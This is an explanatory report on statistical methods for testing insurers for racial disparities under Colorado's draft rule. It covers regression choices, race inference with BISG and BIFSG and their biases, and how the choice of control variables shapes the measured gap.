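In 2025 the Colorado Division of Insurance was preparing a data call, a standard request for policy and claims records, to help it write a testing rule for auto insurers. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025) describes how hard it is to put such data into a form that allows fair comparisons. The Academy mainly argued that regulators cannot identify unfair discrimination by analyzing premiums separately from losses.

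**Coverage.** An auto policy bundles several kinds of insurance, such as liability for injuries to others and collision cover for the customer's own car. The template included claims by coverage, and the Academy wanted premiums broken down the same way. Without that breakdown, differences in what people buy can cancel out differences in price. Suppose White drivers pay $700 for liability and all of them add collision cover for $500. Black drivers pay $900 for liability, and 60% of them add collision cover at the same $500. Both groups pay $1,200 on average, even though Black drivers pay $200 more for liability.

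**Timing.** A loss ratio can mislead if its premiums and claims cover different periods. The Academy gave the example of a six-month policy issued on July 1, 2024, in a data call that ends on July 31. If the premium is $600 and July claims are $60, the loss ratio is 10% using the full premium but 60% using the $100 that pays for July. A group with more new policies would therefore look overcharged if the regulator counted full premiums. Some claims also take years to develop, for example, when an injury proves worse than it first seemed. Insurers set aside reserves for open claims, and the Academy asked the Division to clarify whether it wanted the reserve as of the end of the data call.

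**Policies with several cars or drivers.** A household that pays $1,800 for two cars has a more expensive policy than one that pays $1,000 for one car, but a lower price per car. Dividing the premium by the number of cars is not always enough. Some companies may rate each vehicle separately while others apply factors to the whole policy, and companies use different algorithms to match drivers to cars. If the drivers on a policy belong to different racial groups, the analyst must also decide which group to assign the premium to. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Comment Letter to DISB on their Review of Automobile Insurance* asked for policy-level and vehicle-level data to be clearly separated, and recommended using policies from before, during and after the height of the pandemic.

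A rating factor is a number an insurer uses to adjust a price for some characteristic. One company may multiply the price by 0.8 for drivers who have the characteristic and by 1 for those who lack it, while another uses 1 and 1.25. The Academy points out that these are mathematically equivalent, but a regulator who pooled the raw factors would record a discount at one company and none at the other. Some factors are added rather than multiplied. Driver age can be a separate factor, an input to a model, or both.

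The word "underwriting" is ambiguous. The template required a car's value at the "time of underwriting", which could mean when the customer first bought the policy or when the current term began. Underwriting can also mean declining to renew a policy or setting its price, and insurers may use different credit models for each. If they do, regressing premiums on data from the renewal model would test the wrong system.

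The timing problems are serious only if the outcome includes claims. A test of quoted premiums for one coverage and one car also avoids most of the other problems, but it leaves out costs.

### Logistic regression and marginal effects

For a yes-or-no outcome such as approval, an analyst could code approval as 1 and denial as 0 and fit an ordinary linear regression. The coefficient on race would be a gap in percentage points, but the equation could predict impossible probabilities, such as a 104% chance of approval for a very healthy applicant. Logistic regression keeps every prediction between 0% and 100% by modeling the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability itself.

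In the earlier example of an insurer that approved 90% of White and 84% of Black applicants, the coefficient was about −0.54. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives an odds ratio of 0.58, so a Black applicant's odds of approval were 42% lower than a White applicant's. Black applicants were about 7% less likely to be approved, so reading the 42% as a difference in probability would overstate the disparity.

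Once the regression has control variables, a single coefficient also produces different marginal effects for different people. Suppose the same coefficient applies to low-risk and high-risk applicants:

| | Low-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| White probability of approval | 95% | 60% |
| White odds | 19 | 1.5 |
| Black odds (White odds × 0.583) | 11.1 | 0.875 |
| Black probability of approval | 91.7% | 46.7% |
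| Marginal effect | −3.3 points | −13.3 points |

To get a single figure, the analyst can calculate each applicant's probability twice, once as if the applicant were Black and once as if White, leaving the control variables unchanged, and then average the differences. The result is called the average marginal effect. With the same coefficient, it is −4.3 percentage points if 90% of applicants are low-risk, which is within Colorado's threshold, but −5.8 points if 75% are, in which case the insurer must continue to the variable test.

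The result can also depend on the method of calculation. A common shortcut multiplies the coefficient by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of approval. At 90%, that gives −0.54 × 0.9 × 0.1, or −4.9 points, instead of the actual −6. The shortcut works for small changes in a continuous variable such as age, but a change from one racial group to another isn't small. The draft refers only to "the marginal effects value", so an insurer near the threshold could pass or fail depending on which calculation it chose.

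### Linear and log-linear regression for premiums

In a linear regression, the coefficient has the same units as the outcome. If the outcome is the annual premium per $1,000 of cover, a coefficient of 0.08 means that, when the controls are equal, members of the group pay 8 cents more per $1,000, or $40 more a year for a $500,000 policy.

A dollar figure suits a flat surcharge. But insurers often build prices by multiplying factors, and a 10% surcharge adds $50 to a $500 premium and $200 to a $2,000 premium. A linear regression would combine these into one dollar amount that depends on who is in the sample. A log-linear regression uses the logarithm of the premium as the outcome:

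**ln(premium) = a + g·G + controls + residual**

Here *e* raised to the power *g* is the ratio of the two groups' premiums. A 10% surcharge gives a coefficient of 0.095 at any price level. In the Academy's example of rating factors, the steps from 0.8 to 1 and from 1 to 1.25 are both 0.223 on the log scale.

Huang and Hooker used the log-linear form for their Illinois quotes, comparing ZIP codes where most residents are not White with other ZIP codes and controlling for average claims costs and location in Chicago. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the coefficient was about 0.356, which corresponds to a price ratio of 1.43, or a gap of 43%. Huang and Hooker convert this to $158 a year at the average premium of $370. Reading the coefficient as a percentage would give a gap of only 36%. This error is negligible for small gaps, since a coefficient of 0.05 corresponds to a gap of 5.1%.

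The choice between a linear and a log-linear regression can change the result as well as its units. Suppose every White customer pays $100, while half of Black customers pay $50 and half pay $150. Both groups pay $100 on average, so a linear regression shows no gap. A log-linear regression estimates that Black customers pay 13% less, because averaging logarithms gives less weight to high premiums. A generalized linear model with a log link avoids this by modeling the logarithm of the average premium rather than the average of the logarithms. It still expresses the gap as a ratio, which is 1 in this example.

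## Inferring race from names and addresses

A disparity regression requires each customer's race, which insurers rarely have. They can estimate it from public statistics about names and neighborhoods, but the estimates are wrong for many people. The measured gap can be smaller or larger than the true one, depending on whom the errors affect and how the analyst uses the estimates.

### The BISG and BIFSG formulas

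Health researchers developed Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) to study racial disparities in care when records did not include race. It combines census data on surnames with census data on where people live. For a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g*, the probability of belonging to group *r* is:

**P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ (the sum of this product over all groups)**

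*P(r | s)* is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. *P(g | r)* is the share of all the group's members who live in that area. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 100%. BIFSG, the version in Colorado's draft, also uses *P(f | r)*, the share of the group's members who have first name *f*:

**P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) ÷ (the sum of this product over all groups)**

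Here are both formulas for one applicant, with invented figures:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 55% | 40% | 4% | 1% |
| Residents of the area per million members of the group | 5 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| **BISG probability** | **12%** | **86%** | **2%** | **under 1%** |
| People with the first name per 10,000 members of the group | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
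| **BIFSG probability** | **21%** | **78%** | **1%** | **under 1%** |

In BISG, the product for Black is 0.40 × 50 = 20 and the four products add up to 23.2, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 20 / 23.2 = 86%. The surname alone suggests that the applicant is White, but a Black person is ten times as likely as a White person to live in this area. Adding the first name, which is twice as common among White people as among Black people, lowers the probability to 78%.

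Multiplying the pieces of evidence is valid only if they are independent within each racial group, an assumption called conditional independence. Among Black people, for example, surname must give no information about first name or where someone lives. This assumption is often false. Xin and colleagues note that people may live near relatives who share their surname. If many Black families with the applicant's surname live in this area, 50 per million is too low for a Black person with that name, and the true probability is above 86%.

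Broad racial categories cause the same problem. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) points out that the census puts people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino and other origins in one Asian category. An Asian person named Gupta is more likely than other Asian people to live in the eastern United States, so the surname carries information about location even within that category.

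The formulas also assume that the census describes the people in the test. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) compared the population of the Los Angeles area with people who applied there for a common type of mortgage in 2023. Hispanic people made up 45% of the population but 17% of the applicants. Life insurance applicants may also differ from their neighbors. Names can also be missing from the tables. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had a usable first name, surname and location for 73% of its 148 million tax returns and relied on partial information for the rest.

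Despite these faults, researchers have generally found the probabilities to be well calibrated, which means that about 70% of the people given a 70% probability of being Black are Black. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the input tables of names by race with a list of names for each group, and performed as well as standard BISG in its own tests.

### Labels, cutoffs and probabilities

The analyst still has to turn each set of probabilities into something a regression can use. The simplest way is to label each person with their most likely group. The applicant in the example is labeled Black, and the regression treats that label as certain.

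An analyst who wants fewer wrong labels can set a cutoff, such as 80%, and drop anyone whose highest probability falls below it. With that cutoff, the same applicant counts as Black under BISG but drops out of the sample under BIFSG.

The third option is to keep the probabilities. In a weighted average, the applicant counts with a weight of 0.78 toward the Black average and 0.21 toward the White average. In a regression, the analyst can enter 0.78 in place of the dummy variable's 1. The coefficient then estimates the difference between a person certain to be Black and one certain to be White.

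These methods can give very different answers. Suppose an insurer has 200 customers, all Black or White. Based on their names and addresses, 100 of them have an 80% chance of being Black and the other 100 have a 20% chance, and these probabilities are correct. The first group pays an average of $116 a month and the second pays $104.

| Method | Calculation | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely group | 116 − 104 | $12.00 |
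| Cutoff of 75% | 116 − 104 | $12.00 |
| Cutoff of 90% | Nobody left in the sample | None |
| Weighted averages | 113.60 − 106.40 | $7.20 |
| Probability in the regression | (116 − 104) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) | $20.00 |

The true gap depends on whether Black and White customers with the same estimated chance of being Black pay different prices, which the insurer cannot see. Suppose every Black customer pays $120 and every White customer pays $100. Customers with an 80% chance of being Black then pay $116 on average, those with a 20% chance pay $104, and the true gap is $20. If price instead depends only on address, so that everyone in the first group pays $116 and everyone in the second pays $104, the true gap is $7.20. Both cases produce the same averages, so a larger sample would not distinguish them.

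The American Academy of Actuaries warned in its 2023 letter on Colorado's draft that the conclusion about unfair discrimination may depend on whether a test uses single labels or probabilities, and on whether it uses 2010 or 2020 census data. A year later, the Academy wrote of "many risks and flaws" in the available datasets and inference methods in its comments on the life insurers' counterproposal.

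### How wrong labels mix the groups

Labels shrink a gap because each labeled group contains people from other groups. Suppose Black customers pay $20 more than White customers. Of the customers labeled Black, 74% are Black, and of those labeled White, 10% are Black. Everyone else is White. The customers labeled Black then pay 0.74 × $20 = $14.80 more than the true White average, and those labeled White pay 0.10 × $20 = $2.00 more. The measured gap is:

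**(0.74 − 0.10) × $20 = $12.80**

At the same error rates, a true approval gap of 7 percentage points would appear as about 4.5 points, below the 5-point threshold in Colorado's draft.

Xin and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups and without control variables, the average outcome for each label is a weighted average of the true group averages, where the weights are each group's share of the people with that label. Where most customers are White, White people often make up most of those wrongly labeled as minorities, which pulls the minority averages toward the White one.

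The calculation is valid only if the labeling errors are unrelated to price, meaning that Black customers labeled White pay the same, on average, as Black customers labeled correctly.

### The North Carolina test

North Carolina's voter file contains names as well as self-reported race, so Xin and colleagues could compare inferred race with the real thing for the 1.85 million voters in their premium data. All were licensed drivers in the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters, and the study gave each one the most likely group under BIFSG. Their confusion matrix, a table of labels against reported race, works out as follows in percentages:

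| Label | People with the label | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 26,848 | **66.7%** | 1.7% | 1.4% | 23.5% | 6.8% |
| Black | 379,681 | 0.5% | **73.9%** | 1.0% | 3.0% | 21.6% |
| Hispanic | 100,668 | 1.1% | 2.7% | **74.0%** | 7.0% | 15.2% |
| Other | 36,709 | 11.1% | 27.4% | 6.8% | **20.0%** | 34.7% |
| White | 1,307,952 | 0.5% | 10.7% | 0.9% | 1.7% | **86.1%** |

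The label was right for 81% of all voters, but for only 65% of the 433,825 who reported that they were Black. Another 32% of this group were labeled White.

To isolate the effect of mixing, the study replaced each person's premium with the average for their reported race and regressed those averages on the labels. This ensured that labeling errors were unrelated to price within a racial group. The regression put people labeled Black $2.08 a month above the true White average and people labeled White $0.37 above it, a gap of $1.71. The gap with reported race was $2.66, so mixing removed more than a third of it.

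The next regression used the actual premiums with the inferred labels, as an insurer would have to do:

| Monthly gap relative to White voters | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No controls** | | | | |
| Reported race | $2.04 | $2.66 | $3.55 | $2.53 |
| Mixing alone | $1.68 | $1.71 | $2.52 | $1.33 |
| Inferred race | $1.77 | $3.42 | $3.32 | $2.93 |
| **Age group and gender** | | | | |
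| Reported race | $1.40 | $2.55 | $1.49 | $1.76 |
| Inferred race | $1.39 | $3.26 | $1.51 | $1.77 |
| **Also local income, poverty and unemployment** | | | | |
| Reported race | $1.18 | $1.74 | $1.08 | $1.34 |
| Inferred race | $1.18 | $2.27 | $1.14 | $1.39 |

For Black voters, the gap with inferred race was $3.42, twice what mixing alone would produce and 29% above the gap with reported race. The gap is larger because address affects both the label and the price. Voters of any race who live in a mostly Black ZIP code are more likely to be labeled Black, and they also pay that ZIP code's premium. If mostly Black ZIP codes are more expensive, labeling errors move people with high premiums into the group labeled Black and people with low premiums out of it.

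The pattern of errors across ZIP codes fits this explanation. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above the number implied by statewide proportions, the number of people labeled Black minus the true number rose by about 22. Some of the remaining errors were also associated with premiums after the study controlled for racial composition, local income, poverty and unemployment.

Control variables did not reliably fix the problem. With age and gender in the regression, the Asian and Hispanic gaps were almost the same under reported and inferred race, but the Black gap was still too large under inferred race. It was still 31% too large after the study added the neighborhood variables.

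The data probably exaggerate this effect. The premiums are ZIP-level averages for one standardized driver, so location accounts for much more of the variation than it would among an insurer's real customers. Life insurers may not price by address at all. If address matters less to the outcome, the errors should be less correlated with price, and the shrinkage from mixing is more likely to outweigh their effect.

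### The auto-lending dispute

Whether errors in inferred race overstate or understate a gap became a political question after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used BISG in its 2013 case against Ally Bank. Ally settled for $98 million over the prices it charged minority borrowers for auto loans. Similar cases followed against Honda's finance company and Fifth Third Bank in 2015 and Toyota's finance company in 2016. None of these lenders had recorded borrowers' race, so nobody could check the estimated gaps directly.

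Critics tested the method on mortgages, where lenders record race. A 2014 study by Baines and Courchane for the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, found that regressions with BISG labels tended to overstate racial gaps. According to Xin and colleagues, a 2018 article by Zhang on fair-lending risk reached a similar result. In 2015 the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee published a report with "junk science" in its title about the CFPB's auto-lending work.

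*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) examines the cause of the overstatement. In one of its examples, a lender approves all applicants in a rich neighborhood (70 White and 30 Black) and rejects all applicants in a poor one (30 White and 70 Black). The true approval rates are 70% for White applicants and 30% for Black applicants, a gap of 40 percentage points. An analyst who labels everyone by the majority race of their neighborhood finds rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

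Mislabeling can also shrink the estimated gap if White applicants do better than Black applicants in the same neighborhood. The overall error depends on which effect is stronger. Chen and colleagues inferred race from location alone in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Cutoffs of 50%, 80% and 90% all overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. The overstatement tended to grow with the cutoff, because Black and Hispanic applicants in areas where their own group predominated had lower approval rates than those elsewhere. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

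Weighted averages understated the same gaps. They are correct only if race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same name and address. This holds in the example with two neighborhoods, where weighting gives the correct gap of 40 points. But if Black applicants are also approved less often than White neighbors with the same surname, weighting misses part of the gap. Fisher and colleagues describe an online marketplace for small-business loans where Greenwald and others found an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points with weighted BISG and 2.3 points with race estimated from photographs.

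The critics were right that BISG labels can exaggerate a gap, but this does not show that the CFPB's figures were too high. The bureau published its formula for inferring race in 2014 but, as Fisher and colleagues note, did not explain how it used the resulting probabilities to estimate gaps. Zhang assumed that it entered them directly in a regression. Pace, a fair-lending consultant, simulated that method in 2021. He found no apparent bias in the estimated gap when a lender added a fee by race, but material bias when the fee depended on income in the borrower's neighborhood. Whether the bureau overstated the harm would therefore depend on both its method and how the lenders' prices varied with location.

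### Using surnames to correct the gap

The insurer with 200 customers could not tell whether the gap was $20 or $7.20 because its prices might depend on address. McCartan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing people who live in the same area but have different surnames. Their method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), assumes that surname is not associated with the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other characteristics used to infer race.

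Suppose the 200 customers all live in one neighborhood. Half have a surname that makes them 80% likely to be Black there, and the other half have one that makes them 20% likely. If *B* and *W* are the average Black and White premiums in the neighborhood, then:

**0.8B + 0.2W = 116**

**0.2B + 0.8W = 104**

The solution is *B* = $120 and *W* = $100, a racial gap of $20. Everyone lives in the same place, so address cannot explain the price difference between the two surnames. The method also assumes that surname does not directly affect price, which leaves race as the explanation. Real data contain thousands of surnames and many small areas, and solving the equations directly can produce impossible results such as negative probabilities. BIRDiE instead fits a statistical model that rules these out, then combines the results across areas.

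McCartan and colleagues tested the method on party registration among one million North Carolina voters. The share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher than the share of White voters. Weighted BISG estimated the difference at 24.1 points, most-likely-group labels at 32.5, and BIRDiE, using the same race probabilities, at 48.5. More precise addresses did little to help the older methods. Using census blocks instead of counties increased the share of correct labels from 76% to 80%.

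The assumption about surnames also fails if people face discrimination because of the name itself, or if a broad racial category contains groups with different surnames and different outcomes, such as people of Indian and Vietnamese origin. An analyst can sort surnames into finer ethnic groups, control for those groups and see whether the gap changes. Adding other control variables requires a further assumption. A life insurer that controls for tobacco use, for instance, must assume that surname is unrelated to smoking among people of the same race in the same area.

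Fisher and colleagues, who work at the software company Stratyfy, offer a simpler correction that enters the probabilities in an ordinary regression. They tested it on 54,248 Los Angeles mortgage applications, in which Black applicants' approval rate was 86.9% of White applicants'. A weighted average with standard BISG typically missed this ratio by 10.6 percentage points. Their regression missed it by 2.2 points when they also adjusted BISG to the applicants' incomes. But the mortgage data had no surnames, so they drew one at random for each applicant according to race. This guaranteed that the surnames met the assumption, which real surnames might not.

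This regression also requires that address have no effect of its own on the outcome. In a simulation where living in one area changed the chance of approval by about 30 percentage points, it did worse than the cruder methods. Auto insurers commonly price by location, so they would be safer comparing surnames within areas or inferring race from surname alone. Fisher and colleagues suggest the latter as a fallback, though it gives less precise estimates. Their method so far covers yes-or-no outcomes, and they leave prices to future work. BIRDiE is also built for outcomes with a limited set of values, though McCartan and colleagues write that it can be extended to continuous ones.

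### Reporting a range

An insurer that doesn't want to rely on any of these assumptions can report every gap consistent with its data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that names and addresses cannot establish a single value for the gap unless they perfectly predict race or the outcome, or the analyst adds an assumption. They derive formulas for the smallest range that must contain the true value, assuming only that the insurer's records and the census data describe the same population.

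Suppose an insurer approves 80 of 100 applicants who each have an 80% chance of being Black, and 90 of 100 applicants who each have a 20% chance. It denies 30 people. Each set has enough Black and White applicants for all 30 to be Black or all 30 to be White. If everyone denied is Black, the approval rates are 70% for Black applicants and 100% for White applicants. If everyone denied is White, the rates are reversed. The gap could therefore be anything from 30 percentage points in favor of White applicants to 30 in favor of Black applicants.

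Better predictors narrow the range. Kallus and colleagues obtained small ranges in a study of drug doses, where genetic data predicted race very well, but quite large ranges for mortgages, where the predictors were location and income. Most insurers are closer to the mortgage case.

Elzayn and colleagues get a much narrower range by adding two assumptions. For denials, they would be:

- Among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, Black applicants are denied at least as often as others.
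- Among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability of being Black are denied at least as often as those with a lower one.

The weighted average is then at or below the true gap, and the regression on probabilities is at or above it. For the same 200 applicants, the weighted gap in denials is 6 percentage points and the regression estimate is 16.7. Both exceed Colorado's 5-point threshold, so the insurer would know that the true gap does too. But if only one of the two assumptions holds, both estimates can err in the same direction, leaving the true gap outside the range.

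The method gave a useful answer for the Internal Revenue Service, which does not record taxpayers' race. Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the audit rate for Black taxpayers in 2014 was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than for everyone else, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. The range from the formulas of Kallus and colleagues was too wide to show which group was audited at a higher rate.

Elzayn and colleagues checked their two assumptions by matching about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina voters who had reported their race, and found that both held. An insurer could do the same only if the race of at least some of its customers were known. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold such data and run the comparison without revealing anyone's race to the insurer.

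## Choosing the control variables

A disparity regression compares customers who are alike in the control variables, so whoever picks those variables decides which differences between groups are acceptable. An analyst who leaves out a legitimate cause of price can mistake an ordinary difference in cost for discrimination, and one who includes an input that is itself a source of the disparity can miss a real problem.

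Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, describe choosing a control variable as implicitly permitting differences based on it. A woman who compares her pay only with that of men in the same position implicitly allows her employer to pay other positions differently. Similarly, an analyst who controls for credit history allows the insurer to charge more for poor credit, regardless of the effect on each racial group's average premium.

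### Leaving out a legitimate cause of price

In the autumn of 1973, the graduate division of the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, which led to allegations of bias against women. But as Ritov and colleagues recount, a comparison within departments showed a small bias in favor of women. Women had tended to apply to departments that admitted a smaller share of applicants. The error in the raw comparison is omitted-variable bias, which arises when a variable missing from the regression affects the outcome and differs between the groups.

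Suppose a life insurer sells one type of policy, for one face amount, to women aged 40 who do not smoke. It sets the annual premium in dollars with this formula:

**price = 500 + 3 × risk index + 2 × credit penalty**

The risk index summarizes a customer's medical and family history. The credit penalty comes from external consumer data and rises as credit history gets worse. Race is not an input, but Black customers average 10 points higher than White customers on the risk index and 15 points higher on the credit penalty. The raw gap is therefore 3 × 10 + 2 × 15 = $60.

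The two inputs also tend to rise together. Within each group, both have a variance of 100 and their covariance is 30, so the credit penalty rises by an average of 0.3 points (30/100) for each extra point on the risk index.

To see what a missing control does, compare a short regression that leaves it out with a long regression that includes it:

**short-regression gap = long-regression gap + (effect of omitted control × group difference in it, other controls held fixed)**

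Omitting a control from a linear regression changes the coefficient on group membership by the control's effect on the outcome multiplied by the group difference in the control. The effect is the control's coefficient in the regression that includes it. The group difference is the coefficient on group membership when the omitted control is regressed on group membership and the remaining controls.

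The long regression controls for both inputs, so it reproduces the insurer's formula and gives a gap of $0. A short regression that controls only for the risk index omits the credit penalty, which adds $2 per point. Black customers average 15 more penalty points, but their higher risk index accounts for 0.3 × 10 = 3 of them. The other 12 produce a gap of $2 × 12 = $24.

| Controls | Calculation | Gap |
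|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10 + 2 × 15 | $60 |
| Risk index | 2 × (15 − 0.3 × 10) | $24 |
| Credit penalty | 3 × (10 − 0.3 × 15) | $16.50 |
| Both | Nothing left to explain | $0 |

A control variable absorbs part of the effect of any omitted variable correlated with it. For example, controlling for the risk index reduces the gap by $36, although the index itself adds only 3 × $10 = $30. The other $6 comes from the 3 omitted penalty points that go with a higher index.

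Leaving out a legitimate control can also hide a gap. If Black customers averaged 10 points lower on the risk index instead of 10 points higher, the raw gap would be −$30 + $30 = $0. With the index as a control, Black customers would pay 2 × (15 + 3) = $36 more than White customers in equal health.

Omitting a variable causes no bias if either part of the product is zero. An analyst can leave out family history, for example, if it has no effect on price with the other controls held fixed, or if the groups do not differ in it.

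### Including a variable that carries the disparity

The opposite error is included-variable bias. In the Duke Power case, the company required a high school diploma for jobs that did not need one. *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, presents a simple model of the case. Only employees with a diploma can be promoted, and their chance rises with experience from 0% to 100%.

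Suppose 70% of White employees and 30% of Black employees have a diploma, and the two groups have the same experience. The company promotes 35% of White employees and 15% of Black employees. A regression that controls only for experience shows this gap of 20 percentage points. If the analyst adds the diploma and its interaction with experience, the gap falls to zero, because employees with the same experience and diploma status have the same chance of promotion. The larger regression accurately describes how the company decides promotions, but it does not measure the harm that led the Supreme Court to rule against the company.

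Jung and colleagues call a regression with every available control a "kitchen sink" regression. It is the usual statistical test for disparate treatment because it estimates the effect of race that no other variable explains. They consider it generally inappropriate for disparate impact, which requires comparing people who are equally qualified, even if they differ in other recorded respects. Ritov and colleagues make a similar point about insurance. If the controls include a proxy variable such as ZIP code, requiring equal prices between groups becomes vacuous, because the insurer can still charge different prices by ZIP code.

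In the life insurance example, adding the credit penalty as a control reduces the gap from $24 to $0. If each penalty point goes with $2 more in expected death claims, the $0 estimate is right and the $24 came from omitted-variable bias. If credit history doesn't predict deaths, the $24 estimate is right and the $0 came from included-variable bias. The premiums and regression results are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires claims data.

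Controls that seem harmless can also hide a disparity. Suppose agents steer Black applicants toward "final expense" policies, which cost more per $1,000 of cover. A regression that controls for policy type compares only customers who hold the same type, so its estimate leaves out the effect of steering. Without that control, the estimate would also include price differences between products that customers chose freely. The analyst has to find out how customers came to hold each product before deciding which regression to trust.

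### Four rules for choosing controls

Regulators and insurers have to settle on some general rule, since they cannot debate every variable in every model. Four candidates give very different answers for the same life insurer:

| Rule | What it controls for in the example | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A short fixed list | Neither input | $60 |
| All traditional underwriting factors | Risk index | $24 |
| Everything in the model | Risk index and credit penalty | $0 |
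| Expected claims cost only | A forecast of each customer's claims | $0 to $24, depending on what the credit penalty predicts |

The Colorado Division of Insurance's draft takes the first approach, with five permitted controls. Everyone in the example has the same policy type, face amount, age, gender and tobacco use, so controlling for them leaves the gap at $60. With such a short list, every insurer has the data, a regulator can easily check the work, and an insurer cannot keep adding variables until the gap vanishes. But the draft makes all five controls optional, which allows 32 combinations. An insurer could try them all and submit the one with the smallest gap, since it would only have to report the controls it used.

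The larger problem is false alarms, because an insurer could fail the first test on a difference in health alone. In its 2023 letter, the American Academy of Actuaries asked how the Division had selected the controls, and wrote that health history "would appear appropriate to include". The draft gives no reason for leaving it out. The Division may have meant the five controls as a rough screen, since health history enters later, in the variable test, but by then the insurer has already failed the first test.

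Controlling for all traditional underwriting factors would solve that problem and reduce the gap to $24. But besides health, the draft's list of these factors includes income, assets and other financial details that applicants provide. Information about occupation or behavior qualifies only if it is directly related to mortality, illness or longevity, but the draft sets no such condition for income. If an insurer charged people with low incomes more without any evidence that they died sooner, this rule would allow the resulting gap.

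The list would also become a source of dispute. The Academy suggested adding medical claims data and possibly electronic health records. That may be sensible, but under this rule, the regression would control for any source added to the list instead of testing it, and any racial gap the source explains would be excused.

Controlling for every input to a price formula that leaves out race produces an estimated racial gap of $0, however badly those inputs measure risk. Huang and Hooker point out that pricing algorithms are usually deterministic, meaning that the same profile always gets the same price. Once the regression includes every input in the right form, no price differences remain for race to explain. If a gap does appear, it may only mean that the regression has the wrong functional form, for instance because the analyst fitted a linear equation to prices that the insurer calculates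 by multiplying factors. Controlling for every input makes more sense where people can override the model. Like the life insurers' counterproposal, it can then show whether underwriters treat applicants with identical files differently.

The fourth rule replaces all the separate inputs with a single control, the amount the insurer expects to pay in claims for each customer. Suppose each point on the risk index adds $3 to expected claims. The result then depends on how much each point of the credit penalty adds:

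| Expected claims per penalty point | Gap between customers with equal expected claims | Average price gap minus average claims gap |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $24.00 | $60 − $30 = $30 |
| $1 | $7.75 | $60 − $45 = $15 |
| $2 | $0 | $60 − $60 = $0 |

The last two columns differ because the insurer also overcharges high-risk customers of both races. In the first row, the credit penalty doesn't help predict claims, but it tends to rise with the risk index, so each extra index point adds an average of $3.60 to the price but only $3 to expected claims. The regression attributes the full $3.60 to risk, including the 60-cent overcharge. Black customers average 10 points higher, so they pay $6 more of this overcharge, which is the difference between $24 and $30. To include this $6 in the measured disparity, an analyst can subtract expected claims from each premium and use the remainder as the outcome.

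### Which rule fits Colorado's definition

The expected-cost rule best fits the definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021), the act behind the draft. Under that definition, a disproportionately negative outcome is unfair if it exceeds what "losses and costs for underwriting" and similar factors would reasonably support. A control for expected claims plus the insurer's expenses measures those losses and costs. The rule closes the gap if the credit penalty fully predicts deaths, and leaves a gap that the insurer cannot justify by cost if the penalty predicts none.

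Controlling only for the fixed list would treat a disparity due to health as evidence against the insurer, even where the difference in health matched a difference in losses. Controlling for every variable in the model has the opposite problem, because the test would miss a disparity caused by a credit penalty that doesn't help predict losses. Credit data is the kind of external data the definition describes.

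The case for traditional factors is stronger, because the act exempts medical and family history from testing, which suggests that the legislature considered them legitimate. But the exemption depends on a direct link to mortality, and controlling for expected cost gives medical history the weight that link justifies.

Some doubt remains because the definition's phrase "including losses and costs" leaves room for other justifications, which the act does not name. An insurer might argue, for example, that a variable helps it detect fraud. Huang and Hooker note that choosing a fairness criterion involves a normative commitment, and here a regulator would have to decide which justifications count before a regression could control for them.

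### Risk-adjusted regression

Jung, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler, Shroff and Goel worked out a method for controlling for risk alone in *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*. Their risk-adjusted regression has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's risk from all the available information.
2. Regress the decision on group membership and estimated risk, with no other controls.
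3. Calculate how far the result could change if the risk estimates are wrong.

The first step can use hundreds of variables without causing included-variable bias, because each one affects the result only to the extent that it predicts risk. In the Duke Power case, a diploma unrelated to job performance would get no weight in this step.

The researchers tested the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City from 2008 to 2011. An officer who stops someone may frisk them if the officer believes they have a weapon, so the relevant risk is the chance of finding one. Officers frisked 44% of the White pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The size of the disparity depended heavily on the controls:

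| Controls | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, relative to White pedestrians |
|---|---|
| None | About 1.7 times |
| Every factor recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk only | About 2 times |

The raw comparison understated the disparity because White pedestrians were more likely to be armed. An estimated 2.7% of White pedestrians carried a weapon, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians. The regression with every factor understated the disparity even more because it controlled for reasons such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but only weakly predicted whether someone had a weapon.

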